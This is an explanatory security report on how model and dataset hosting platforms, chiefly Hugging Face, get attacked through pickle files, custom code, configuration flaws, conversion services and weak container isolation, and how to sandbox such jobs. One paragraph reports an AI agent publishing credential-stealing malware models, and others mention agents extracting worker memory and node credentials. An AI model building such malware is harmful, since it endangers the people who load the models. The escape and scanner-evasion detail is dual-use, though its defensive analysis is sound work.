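Decoders turn compressed pictures, sound and scientific arrays into values that a program can use. Programmers usually write decoders in C or C++ for speed, but these languages leave much of the memory checking to the programmer. A file typically includes the size of its contents. If a decoder relies on a false size, it may read or write past the end of the memory it has set aside.

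When the decoder reads too far, it can return whatever is next in memory. A worker puts the decoder's output in a table, so those bytes may end up in the preview. The agents at Hugging Face used a malformed HDF5 dataset to obtain a small piece of a production worker's memory in this way. Writing too far is usually worse, because it can overwrite data that the program relies on and sometimes lets the file's author take control of the process. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI reports that this happened in July.

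Loading scripts, external storage and template expressions worked as designed, and an operator can remove the risk by disabling them. A memory error is a bug in code that the platform needs, so there is no feature to disable. Strict types help only a little, because a declared size can be a valid whole number and still be wrong. The decoder has to compare it with the amount of data actually present.

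Operators can reduce the risk by accepting fewer formats and installing updates quickly. Developers can rewrite decoders in languages such as Rust that prevent most memory errors. They can also use fuzzing, in which a program feeds a decoder huge numbers of damaged files to find the ones that make it fail. These measures are unlikely to eliminate every bug in a large decoder, so the platform still has to limit what a compromised worker can reach.

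Hugging Face also faces commercial pressure in the other direction, because users want the viewer to display whatever they upload. The release of the datasets library that dropped loading scripts also moved audio and video decoding to a component that depends on FFmpeg, a very large media library written mainly in C. A later release added a medical-imaging format. Hugging Face could use fewer decoders by accepting only Parquet, but that would inconvenience many uploaders, and Parquet readers have flaws too. PyArrow, the main Python library for Parquet, had a flaw that let a malicious file run code until its developers fixed it in 2023.

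### How common malicious configurations are

The best-known study of configuration files looked at models, not datasets. Ding, Fu and colleagues collected data from 150,000 Hugging Face repositories for *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025). They began with simple rules that searched the settings for file paths, web addresses and references to other repositories:

| What the rules looked for | Repositories flagged |
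|---|---|
| File paths | 13,091 |
| Web addresses | 1,324 |
| References to other repositories | 35,761 |

These figures are less alarming than they sound because the rules were very loose. The rule for other repositories flagged a model if the name stored in its configuration differed from its repository's name. That often happens innocently, when somebody adapts another person's model and leaves the old name in the file.

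Ding and colleagues then examined 1,000 of the flagged repositories with a tool called ConfigScan. It gives a language model the configuration and a summary of the readme, and the model judges what the settings would do when a user follows the author's instructions. A second model scores and criticises the answer. ConfigScan picked out two repositories, both of which pointed to unknown repositories elsewhere, and a manual check confirmed that the other 998 were harmless.

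Even the two are weak evidence of crime. The paper calls them both malicious and a potential risk, and one belongs to an account named HuggingWorm, which suggests a researcher's demonstration. The study is better evidence that reviewers can rarely judge a setting without seeing the code that reads it. For example, a file path in a configuration may be a label that no program uses or the first file the loader opens.

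Research published in 2026 has mostly continued to study models. The January study by Siddiq and colleagues covered custom code that runs when a model loads. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), published in June, monitored PyTorch and Keras models as they loaded, using Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. Manual inspection confirmed that every model its system flagged was malicious. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), published in November, also judges models by their behaviour and reports four malicious ones on the platform. One of them gave an outside server remote control of the victim's computer, and Hugging Face removed it within two days.

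None of these studies counts datasets that misuse file references or template fields. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a similar gap in existing defences, which focus on the integrity of binary files and rarely cover templates or configuration metadata.

Outsiders would struggle to produce such a count. They can download public datasets and search them for suspicious references, but they can't see which datasets made a production worker open the wrong file, or which ones their authors deleted soon afterwards. Hugging Face could see this in its logs, but it gave no number in its forum reply about abuse of the viewer.

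## How model files and conversion services run code

Hugging Face stopped supporting dataset loading scripts in 2025, but it could not easily drop support for models that run code. Many popular models still come in a format that can run code when a program opens the file, and others don't work without their author's Python code. Most research on this problem concerns the risk to people who download these models. A platform also has to consider which of its own machines open models and what else those machines can access.

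### Pickle

A program saves a trained model by serializing it, which means turning the objects in memory into a file. Deserialization rebuilds the objects from the file. Python's built-in tool for both is pickle, and PyTorch, the most widely used framework for developing models, has long relied on it.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python carries out in order when a program loads the file. Most do harmless things such as creating a number or adding an item to a list, but some import a Python function by name and call it with arguments from the file. Legitimate models need such calls. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tensor (a block of numbers) whose pickle names the function that reads the weights back from disk. However, pickle doesn't limit which functions a file can name, so an attacker can name one that runs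 operating-system commands. The commands run during loading, before anyone has used the model, and the model may work normally afterwards.

Security researchers have warned about this danger since 2011, yet pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found pickle models in 44.9% of them. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models had risen from 500 million to 2.1 billion in two years, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of differences between pickle implementations.

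*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories. It counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas Kellas and colleagues included older ones, so part of the drop comes from the difference in method. New authors seem to be moving to other formats, but people keep downloading the old models.

The damage depends on who opens the file:

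| What opens the pickle model | Where its code runs |
|---|---|
| A user's program | The user's computer |
| An inference service that answers requests with the model | The machine of the platform or its cloud partner |
| A Space that loads the model for visitors | The platform's machine, inside the Space's container |
| A service that converts the model to another format | The platform's machine |
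| A scanner that reads the instructions without carrying them out | Nowhere |

An attacker can therefore use one file against both a student who downloads it and the platform that hosts it. In a test described in the next section, the security company Wiz demonstrated an attack of this kind on a platform, targeting Hugging Face's inference service.

### Custom code and the trust_remote_code setting

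A model with an unusual design needs custom Python code that defines how the loading library uses its weights. In their January 2026 study, Siddiq and colleagues counted repositories with such code on five hubs, using a tag that marks them and the file names that loading libraries look for. They found custom code in 36,697 of Hugging Face's 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%), 3.20% of OpenCSG's and 4.65% of ModelScope's. All 42 repositories on the two small hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, relied on it. On Hugging Face, the number of new repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta and Alibaba both released new model families.

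The researchers then found that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files could run during loading, and checked those files with four analysis tools. Each tool flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. These flags are weak evidence of malice, because one tool mostly flagged a minor programming habit and more than four-fifths of the matches from the malware-signature tool were for a 3D graphics file format. The results from Semgrep, which searches for risky code patterns, are more worrying. About two-thirds of the weaknesses it classified on Hugging Face were unsafe deserialization, so custom code often reintroduces the pickle problem.

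Siddiq and colleagues also read more than 600 developer discussions and found that many people misunderstood trust_remote_code. Some thought the setting only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning, which means always loading one fixed version of a repository. Pinning is a separate precaution, and it is useful because an author, or someone who has stolen the author's password, can change the code after a user has reviewed it.

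Sometimes the platform has to make this choice itself, because a hosting or evaluation service needs the setting on to run models with custom code. Developers complained of trouble deploying such models on managed services such as Amazon's SageMaker, partly because hosts restrict remote code. As of October 2025, none of the five hubs comprehensively sandboxed custom code at loading time.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, which the software company JFrog found on 24 November 2026. An AI agent published a fake language model whose Python files stole credentials from anyone who loaded it with the setting on. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine and exposed its API key and database password. The same account later published a second model that had no weights, and Hugging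 Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

### What safetensors removes and leaves

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file contains the weights as plain numbers, with a header that gives each tensor's name, type, shape and position. The loader only has to copy numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function, so opening an untrusted file doesn't run code from it unless the loader has a bug.

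The safetensors format leaves several risks in place. A repository can hold safetensors weights next to hostile Python code, and users still need that code if the model's design is unusual. Authors often keep the old pickle file after converting a model. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with both formats had 1.70 billion monthly downloads in March 2025. An attacker can also change the weights themselves so that the model misbehaves on certain inputs, which no file format can prevent. Model signing, covered in a later section, at least lets users check who produced the weights.

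A model format made of plain data is not necessarily safe. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared five frameworks and five hubs, then manually examined the source code of two tools that promised secure loading of whole models, Keras (a popular framework) and skops (a library that Hugging Face introduced for scikit-learn models). Both describe a model in JSON, a text format that contains no instructions. But the loader has to turn that description back into working Python objects, and if the description can name arbitrary functions, loading it is about as dangerous as loading a pickle file.

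The researchers found six new flaws, three in each tool, all of which let a model run code as it loaded. The developers have since fixed all six. During the disclosure, Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code" and that it would no longer treat Keras's safe mode as a security boundary. Safetensors is safer than these formats because it can express much less.

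The name "safe mode" seems to have reassured people more than it should. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 practitioners who had loaded or shared models. On a ten-point scale, their average comfort with a piece of Keras loading code rose from 4.5 to 7.8 when safe mode was on, and the number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. The effect was large, though the sample was small and recruited through social media and direct invitations.

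### What upload scanners check

Hugging Face's upload scanners include ClamAV for general malware, TruffleHog for leaked secrets, PickleScan for pickle files, and two more from Protect AI and JFrog. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented platform-level scanning at the other four hubs they studied.

A pickle scanner compares the functions that a file imports with lists of safe and dangerous ones. Some functions are hard to classify because both harmless and malicious models can use them. For example, many image-recognition models need getattr, which also caused most of the false leads in dataset scripts.

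Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's labels for the pickle models in their sample. Of the 8,859 files with a scan result, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 had no valid result. The researchers inspected the "unsafe" and unlabelled files by hand and found nothing malicious, so every "unsafe" label in this sample was a false alarm. These false alarms don't make the scanner useless, because Hugging Face removes malicious models it knows about and few would survive long enough to become popular. But about a third of the labelled files carried a caution, and users who see that many warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

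The same team ran three scanners on those 706 harmless files and on nine hostile test files, seven from earlier researchers and two of its own:

| Scanner | Harmless files wrongly flagged, of those it could read | Hostile test files detected |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.2% | 0 of 9 |
| PickleScan | 25.4% | 2 of 9 |
| Fickling | 99.6% | 0 of 9 |

ModelScan's false-alarm rate looks better than it is because the scanner could not read about 30% of the harmless files. The detection results understate performance on ordinary malware, which is easier to catch than the nine hostile files that researchers designed to expose weaknesses in scanners.

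Qin and colleagues built a scanner, DITTO, which simulates the pickle instructions and uses a language model to judge what the risky functions are for. On a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. But the team also assembled the benchmark, and attackers have had little time to adapt to DITTO.

Digregorio and colleagues tested the labels that Hugging Face shows users. With the company's permission, they uploaded exploits for the six flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labeled three "unsafe" and two "safe", and never gave the sixth a final label. Both "safe" files were in the skops format, which none of the scanners supported. Hugging Face shows the most severe result from any scanner, so a file in a format that no scanner supports gets the same label as one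 that passed every check. A label such as "not scanned" would be more accurate.

These scanners also cover custom code poorly. Siddiq and colleagues ran several of them on their collection and got no findings in the Python code that runs during loading, because the scanners mainly examine model files.

### Why a refusal is stronger than a warning

Most programs download a model by name without anyone visiting its web page, so a warning there goes unread. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database had flagged as of January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 code repositories. Other people had also built 419 new models on flagged ones.

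In addition, 1,239 Spaces referred to a flagged model. In those cases the platform's own machines may open the file, but in an environment meant for running strangers' code.

The researchers analysed 1,156 Python files for recurring patterns in how developers load these models. None of the patterns included a check of the model's origin or integrity.

Some of these figures exaggerate the danger. A flagged model may be harmless, as Qin and colleagues' inspection showed, and the flagged model that appears most often on GitHub is a test model that Hugging Face made. The 554 loading calls that Nguyen and colleagues count as risky include some that only leave out PyTorch's protective setting. PyTorch has turned that setting on by default since version 2.6, so those calls are risky only with older versions. The main finding, that the warnings do not reach the code that loads the models, is more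 reliable.

PyTorch's weights-only loading is a protective setting that permits only a short list of functions needed to rebuild tensors. The loading code stops if the file names any other function, so users don't have to notice or interpret a label. The setting also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 219 of them (15.4%) held at least one model that the restricted loader would reject. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads a month. Some libraries, such as the language-processing library flair, turn the protection off so that their models keep working.

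Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce this drawback. The tool analyses a library's source code to work out which functions that library's models legitimately need, and permits only those. In their tests, it loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones.

A platform can tolerate rejected files more easily than a user can. A user whose loader rejects a file has no model to work with, but if a platform's converter rejects a file, only one repository lacks a converted copy, and its author can upload safetensors instead.

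### The conversion bot

To move its users off pickle, Hugging Face ran a service that converted PyTorch models to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, including somebody else's. The service downloaded the model, loaded it, saved the weights in the new format and offered the result to the owner in a pull request from an official account called SFconvertbot.

In 2024 the AI-security company HiddenLayer pointed out that the service had to open the dangerous files to replace them. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes how the company's researchers submitted a specially made model and confirmed that the model's code ran on the live service and could contact an outside server. The service was a Space, so the code was confined to a container and posed little direct risk to the rest of Hugging Face. But the same container held the bot's access token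 in an environment variable, and an attacker could have used the token to propose changes to any public repository under the name of a trusted Hugging Face account. HiddenLayer says it stopped after confirming the problem and did not take the token.

Owners had good reason to trust the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some of its changes. Weights are millions of numbers, so a reviewer cannot read a change to them as they would a change to source code, or see whether somebody has tampered with them. The service compared the sizes of the old and new files, but the check ran in the same process as the uploaded model, where hostile code could interfere with it.

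HiddenLayer also built its own similar Space and found that changes made by one request were still there for the next. If the real service behaved the same way, one malicious model could have altered every later conversion and stolen the tokens of users who submitted private repositories.

An attacker using this route would have gone almost directly from an uploaded file to published models, without touching Hugging Face's internal network or source control. HiddenLayer reported no actual abuse, though it asked whether someone might already have compromised the service. It says it told Hugging Face before publication so that the company could shut the service down or add safeguards. It does not describe a fix, so it is unclear what Hugging Face changed or when.

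The general rule is that the process which parses a stranger's file should not have an identity that can publish. A safer converter would have two parts:

- **The parser** opens the pickle file in a fresh container with no credentials and no internet access, writes a safetensors file and then shuts down.
- **The publisher** never opens a pickle file. It reads the safetensors output, checks the names and shapes of the tensors, and opens the pull request with a token that works only for the repository in question.

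A hostile model could still produce bad weights in its own converted copy, but it could not reach anyone else's repository or affect the next job. This arrangement takes more engineering than a single script, which is probably why small helper services often lack it. The dataset workers in July 2026 had a similar weakness because they also held credentials while opening strangers' files.

People who convert models themselves face the same risk without the protection of a platform's container. The conversion function described in Zero Day Initiative's 2025 advisory runs with the privileges of the user who calls it. Zero Day Initiative reported a flaw in the function to an outside bug-bounty programme in October 2025, and the vendor rejected the report a month later. The advisory was published in December with no fix, and recommended that people restrict their use of the product.

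### The flaw reported in June 2026

For about six months, loading a model could run an attacker's code on some users' machines even if they avoided pickle and left trust_remote_code off. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (4 June 2026) reported that a flaw, CVE-2026-4372, let a model's configuration file run code.

Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains how three design decisions in the transformers library combined to let a downloaded configuration make the library run outside code. The library copied every setting from the downloaded configuration into its own configuration object, including internal settings that outsiders were never supposed to control. One of these could name a repository containing a kernel, which is code that speeds up a model's attention calculations. The library then downloaded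 the kernel and imported it as Python without asking the user. The developers had restricted the public version of this setting but overlooked the internal one.

The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only on machines that also had the optional kernels package. OSV's database entry, *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0, but Pluto's narrower range is probably right because Pluto identifies the August 2025 change that introduced the vulnerable code.

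Pluto's count of 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions is a poor measure of how many people were at risk, because automated systems download the library repeatedly and the kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto argues that machines with the kernels package tend to be valuable, with graphics chips and cloud credentials. It reports no attacks that used the flaw.

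Hugging Face released the fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March 2026, ten days after Pluto's first report. The library now ignores the dangerous internal settings when they appear in a downloaded configuration. It also requires trust_remote_code before loading a kernel from outside Hugging Face's official collection. The second change is more durable because it still applies if an attacker finds another way to name a kernel. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted settings to a list of forbidden ones, since developers can't foresee every setting that might become dangerous.

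The release notes mentioned a security vulnerability in a line about routine kernel fixes, with no severity rating. The public vulnerability record did not appear until 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the release, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

Other flaws weakened the same protection in 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* records that in version 5.2.0, one type of image-matching model could override the user's refusal through its configuration. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in Hugging Face's library for image-generation models. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) describes a milder flaw that caused the Transformers library to save a model's code on the user's disk before asking permission, although it still asked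 before running the code. PyTorch's weights-only loader also had a critical flaw in 2025.

The trust_remote_code check protects only the loading routes that apply it, as with the datasets library's list of permitted web addresses. Turning trust_remote_code off is still worthwhile, but a platform that loads strangers' models should assume that the check will sometimes fail. Pluto recommends loading these models in isolated processes with no production credentials and tight limits on outgoing connections.

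## Isolating jobs that run strangers' code

Hugging Face can refuse datasets that contain scripts, but it can't refuse all code, because Spaces and inference on custom models depend on running what users write. Other hosted services offer notebooks, documents in which users write and run code one piece at a time. Platforms also build container images from instructions that users supply.

A platform that runs strangers' code has to assume that some jobs are hostile and isolate every job. The usual choices are an ordinary container, a container with gVisor (a second kernel that runs as a normal program), and a small virtual machine run with a tool such as Firecracker or Kata Containers.

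### What ordinary containers share

Linux separates containers with several kernel features. Namespaces give each container its own view of files, processes and the network, control groups limit its memory and processor time, and seccomp filters block some of its system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, and Moore and Zenla (2025) argue in *Goldilocks Isolation* that a kernel bug is therefore often enough to defeat these protections. Their company, Edera, sells a competing product based on virtual machines, but a flaw that became public in April 2026 supports their argument.

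The Copy Fail flaw was in Linux kernels from 2017 until it was fixed in 2026. Im (2026), in *Copy Fail*, explains how an attack using it can cross from one container to another. When a program reads a file, Linux keeps a copy in memory, in the page cache, to speed up later reads. Containers often start from the same base files, such as a standard Python installation, and they then share one cached copy. Copy Fail let an unprivileged process change that copy, four bytes at a time. A hostile job could alter a Python file that jobs in other containers were about to load, and they would run the altered code. The file on disk stayed the same, so a disk scanner would not detect the change. Im also used the flaw to get from an unprivileged container to full control of a Kubernetes node on Amazon's cloud.

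Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) warned that a working exploit was already in circulation. Daytona (2026), which hosts sandboxes for AI, tested its own machines and found that, before the fix, one customer's sandbox could have altered cached files visible to another customer's sandbox. Daytona did not observe an escape to the host.

Operators could block Copy Fail with a seccomp filter, because the exploit needed a kernel cryptography interface that most programs never use. Running containers without root privileges helps less. *CVE-2026-31431* (dragonsreach.it, 2026) reports that the kernel denied the exploit root access in a lab test of the setup used on the build machines of GNOME, a desktop software project. But containers without root privileges still share a page cache, and the same author cites Copy Fail as a reason to run each build job in its own virtual machine.

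The program that starts containers can have flaws as well. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes three in runc, which Docker and Kubernetes use by default. The flaws let a container write to protected files that control the host's kernel, and an attacker could trigger them through settings in the instructions for building an image. CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes, considers the risk much lower for operators who run only images they have vetted, but a platform that builds strangers' images cannot limit itself to vetted ones.

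### gVisor

gVisor puts a program called the Sentry between the job and the host. The Sentry answers the job's system calls with its own code for files, memory and networking, which its developers wrote in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. According to gVisor's documentation, the Sentry never passes a job's system call through to the host. It does make a limited set of calls of its own, for example when the job needs information from the host that it has permission to see.

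The job therefore cannot reach most Linux kernel bugs. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) examines an earlier flaw in Linux networking and explains that, even if the Sentry had had the same bug, the attacker would have gained control of the Sentry, not the host. Im includes gVisor among the barriers that stop Copy Fail, since a job inside it does not use the host's page cache.

Moore and Zenla object that gVisor still leaves a shared kernel underneath. They are right that the Sentry is a process on the host, so an intruder who takes it over can attack the host through the system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. Unless the operator has made a configuration mistake, this takes two flaws, while escaping an ordinary container takes one. gVisor's own tools also have bugs. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-2713* records one in the program that starts the sandboxes, which gave unprivileged users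 access to restricted files, though the record does not describe a job escaping its sandbox.

### Small virtual machines

Each virtual machine has its own kernel. A hypervisor on the host, usually the part of Linux called KVM, divides the hardware among the machines with help from the processor. Kata Containers runs each Kubernetes pod in a lightweight virtual machine. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services maintains, emulates only a few simple devices, so a hostile job has less code to attack. In either case, a job that exploits Copy Fail gains control of a kernel that nobody else uses.

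The host still provides the hypervisor, the emulated devices and whatever files it passes in. Researchers found flaws in all of these in 2026:

- **Firecracker's device code.** According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a job with root in its virtual machine could crash the Firecracker process and might be able to run code on the host. Only operators who had turned on an optional type of device connection were exposed, and running code required further conditions. AWS says none of its services was affected.
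- **Kata's default settings.** GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026) records that anyone allowed to create a pod could expose the host's entire file system to the virtual machine. This is worse for a cluster whose customers write their own pod settings than for a platform that accepts only a model from them.
- **Kata's file sharing.** In one configuration, the service that passes files into the virtual machine ran on the host as root with no sandbox around it. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) explains that root inside the machine could therefore become root on the host. Version 3.31.0 fixed both Kata flaws.
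- **KVM.** The flaw called Januscape let a virtual machine corrupt the memory of its host's kernel. It dated from 2010 and worked on both Intel and AMD processors, according to Paganini (2026), in *Januscape*.

Firecracker comes with a second barrier, the jailer, which confines the Firecracker process in case a job breaks out of the virtual machine. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) reports a flaw in the jailer that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host.

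Virtual machines are still stronger than containers despite these flaws. Two of the flaws depended on optional features or particular configurations, and one required permission to create pods. Januscape was the most serious because KVM is so widely used, but it works only where the host permits nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run its own virtual machines (Arnold, 2026, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*). A job that serves a model doesn't need this feature, so an operator with its own physical servers can turn it off on the host. Turning it off inside the job's virtual machine would not help, because the attack comes from there. Google offers up to $250,000 for a full escape from a KVM virtual machine, which suggests it expects such escapes to be rare.

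Most rented cloud servers are already virtual machines, so a platform that wants to run Kata or Firecracker needs either nested virtualization or a whole physical server. According to Moore and Zenla, a physical server at AWS costs more than $4 an hour, while the smallest virtual one costs less than one cent. That comparison exaggerates the extra cost of a physical server, because it is far larger and can run many jobs at once.

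### What the barriers cost

Moore and Zenla also measured how long each barrier takes to start a container:

| Barrier | What the job shares with the host | What an intruder needs to get out | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container (Docker) | The whole kernel, including cached files | A flaw in the kernel or in the program that starts containers | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | The few system calls that the Sentry makes | A flaw in the Sentry and another in what it can reach | 0.68 s |
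| Kata | The hypervisor, emulated devices and a file-sharing service | A flaw or bad setting in any of these | 1.9 s |
| Firecracker | The hypervisor and a few emulated devices | A flaw in either | 2.4 s |

*Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running AI agents in Firecracker, reports a boot time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. This figure probably isn't comparable to Moore and Zenla's, which covers all the time until a container is running. Their abstract reports only 0.38 seconds for Docker, so the small gap between Docker and gVisor means little.

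A two-second start matters more for short jobs. On these numbers, Firecracker takes about 1.8 seconds longer to start than an ordinary container, which is 3% of a one-minute dataset conversion. For the 50-millisecond Python calls that *Sandlock* (2026) considers, even a container takes longer to start than the call takes to run. An operator can hide much of the delay by starting virtual machines in advance, as long as each one still serves a single job.

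The effect on throughput is harder to state in one number. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare company's use of gVisor for AI agents, reports 2 to 5 milliseconds of added delay per new network connection and 20 to 40% overhead when reading files in sequence. Neither matters much for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model, but the file-reading overhead would noticeably slow a dataset converter that reads files all day.

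Memory tests in *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) found gVisor slower than ordinary containers from the start, because it keeps two sets of memory mappings. Ordinary containers slowed down as their neighbours used more memory, but Firecracker machines did not, apart from a slow period just after start-up. Containers may therefore lose some of their speed advantage on a crowded host. In the web-server test in *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026), Kata had the lowest throughput at almost every file size, while runc generally did best.

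### Why GPUs make isolation harder

A model usually needs a graphics chip (GPU), which the job reaches through a driver in the host's kernel. The container's libraries have to work with that driver, so a helper program on the host connects the two when the container starts. Many AI hosts use NVIDIA's Container Toolkit for this.

In May 2025 Wiz reported a critical flaw in the toolkit. *NVIDIAScape* explains that one of the toolkit's helpers ran on the host with high privileges but accepted settings from the container image. An attacker who built an image could use those settings to make the helper load code from it, and so take over the host. This happened during container setup, before any program inside the container had started, so limits on the running container would not have helped. NVIDIA published the fix in July.

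Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, according to The Hacker News (2025). Probably far fewer were in serious danger, because many companies with the toolkit run only their own images. AI hosts that accept customers' images were the most exposed.

In *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe an earlier bug in the same toolkit that let a specially made image access the host's file system. They tried it on two companies that run customers' models. At Replicate, they found the password to a central task queue that carried other customers' prompts and results. At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, they found credentials for a cluster of 727 nodes, with access to customers' models, source code and secrets.

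Ben-Sasson and Riancho recommend virtual machines or gVisor, but the case for either is weaker when a job needs a GPU. gVisor has to forward the job's GPU requests to the host's NVIDIA driver, which again exposes bugs in that driver to attack. Firecracker supports only a few devices, and these have not traditionally included GPUs. Kata can assign a whole card to one virtual machine, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the toolkit inside that machine gains control of nothing else. But nobody else can use the expensive card while the customer's model sits idle, which gives hosts a strong commercial reason to keep many customers' containers on shared GPU machines.

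### Hugging Face in 2024

Wiz tested Hugging Face's isolation in 2024. Its researchers uploaded a private copy of the language model GPT-2 with hostile code in its pickle file and asked the inference service to run the model. The service ran the hostile code. Wiz notes that the service would run a pickle model even if the platform's scanners had marked the file as dangerous.

The code was now in a pod on a shared Kubernetes cluster. From there it could contact the cloud metadata service and get the node's identity, which let the researchers list the cluster's pods and read secrets. Wiz's short summary says they reached other customers' models, Spaces and datasets. The full report mostly says they could have, and the steps it describes support this more cautious claim.

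Wiz writes that it used "container escape techniques", but its technical account does not describe a kernel flaw. The researchers got out of the pod using credentials it could collect over the network. gVisor or Kata alone would not have stopped them, because even a perfectly sandboxed job can collect those credentials if the network lets it reach the metadata service. Wiz therefore recommended blocking that access.

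Spaces did better at first. The researchers supplied a hostile application and found its environment "quite restrictive and isolated" once it was running. They then moved their code into the build instructions, so that it ran while the platform built the application's container image.

The build machine was connected to an internal registry, where the platform stores finished images. The registry also held other customers' images and did not limit each build to its own, so the researchers could have read or replaced every image in it. An attacker who replaced images with malicious ones would have run code inside other customers' Spaces the next time the platform started them from the registry.

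Hugging Face replied that it had resolved all the issues. It said it had more strictly separated the areas where models run from the rest of its systems and had begun using Wiz's products to find vulnerabilities and unsafe cloud settings. It kept supporting pickle because so many users depended on it. Hugging Face did not explain in its reply what had changed in the registry or in access to the metadata service. The 2024 fixes evidently did not cover every service that opened uploads, because in July 2026 the agents got node credentials from the metadata service through dataset workers.

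### Why builds need the same isolation

Building an application's image runs a stranger's code just as running the application does, because the build instructions can include any command the user likes. Engineers can easily overlook this because visitors never see the build and it only prepares the application. A build also tends to need more access than the finished application. It has to download packages from the internet and store its result in a registry, which a running chatbot has no reason to write to.

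The service is only as safe as its weaker stage, since the uploader controls the code in both. *Sandlock* points out that gVisor can cause problems for build tools that depend on fine details of system calls. This gives operators a reason to use ordinary containers for builds, where an attacker could reach the three runc flaws.

A small virtual machine avoids most of those compatibility problems because it runs a real Linux kernel. The platform can start a new one for each build and give it no password for the registry. When the build finishes, a separate service collects the image and stores it only under the uploader's name. The safetensors conversion bot lacked this separation of duties. The machines that run applications should request each image by its digest, so that they reject an image that somebody has replaced.

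### Replicate and SAP

Wiz found comparable problems at other hosts in 2024. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* points out that anyone who uploads a model to Replicate can run code there, because customers can package a model as a complete container image. Each model ran in a separate container from the trusted process that gave it instructions, but the two shared a network connection. The trusted process sent its access tokens over that connection without encryption, so a hostile model could have copied them.

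Replicate's *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* says the company already knew it had to encrypt the traffic, but believed that network isolation gave it more time. Nobody had noticed the shared connection. Replicate removed the network privileges that the attack needed within 24 hours of speaking to Wiz, just over two weeks after the first report, and encrypted the traffic later that month. It found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw.

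SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models, had a stricter network. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes a training job that could contact almost nothing at first. SAP had forbidden jobs to run as root but not to run under the same user number as the network filter, and the filter did not restrict its own traffic. Once past it, the researchers found internal services that trusted anything on the network:

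- A logging server gave out cloud keys from its own configuration.
- Six file shares held customers' code and training data and asked for no password.
- An installation service, also without a password, exposed credentials that could change SAP's container images. It also let the researchers make themselves administrators of the cluster, where they could read customers' cloud credentials.

Wiz found a way around SAP's first fix after 12 days. SAP had fixed everything by mid-May 2024, almost four months after the first report, and Wiz says no customer data was compromised.

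None of these attacks on Hugging Face's inference service, Replicate's shared network and SAP used a flaw in the Linux kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* says of its own product that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture." The evidence is skewed because Wiz chose the targets and specialises in cloud configuration. Even so, an operator that moved every job to Firecracker but left its internal network open would have spent a lot of money and remained vulnerable to all three attacks.

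### Choosing a barrier

When an operator chooses the barrier, it should therefore also decide what each job can contact and with which credentials. Some jobs need no ordinary network. *Tracekit Box* uses a Firecracker feature that lets the host open only selected channels, which would be enough to send a converter its file and collect the result.

The recommendations below assume the operator installs kernel updates promptly and blocks every job from reaching the metadata service. "Internal network" means the platform's own systems, including its registries and databases.

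| Job | Suitable barrier | Network access | Credentials allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting a dataset or model file | gVisor or a small virtual machine, new for each job | None, apart from a channel for the file and the result | None |
| Inference on plain weights with the platform's own code | Ordinary container | Requests and answers for that model | Read access to that model |
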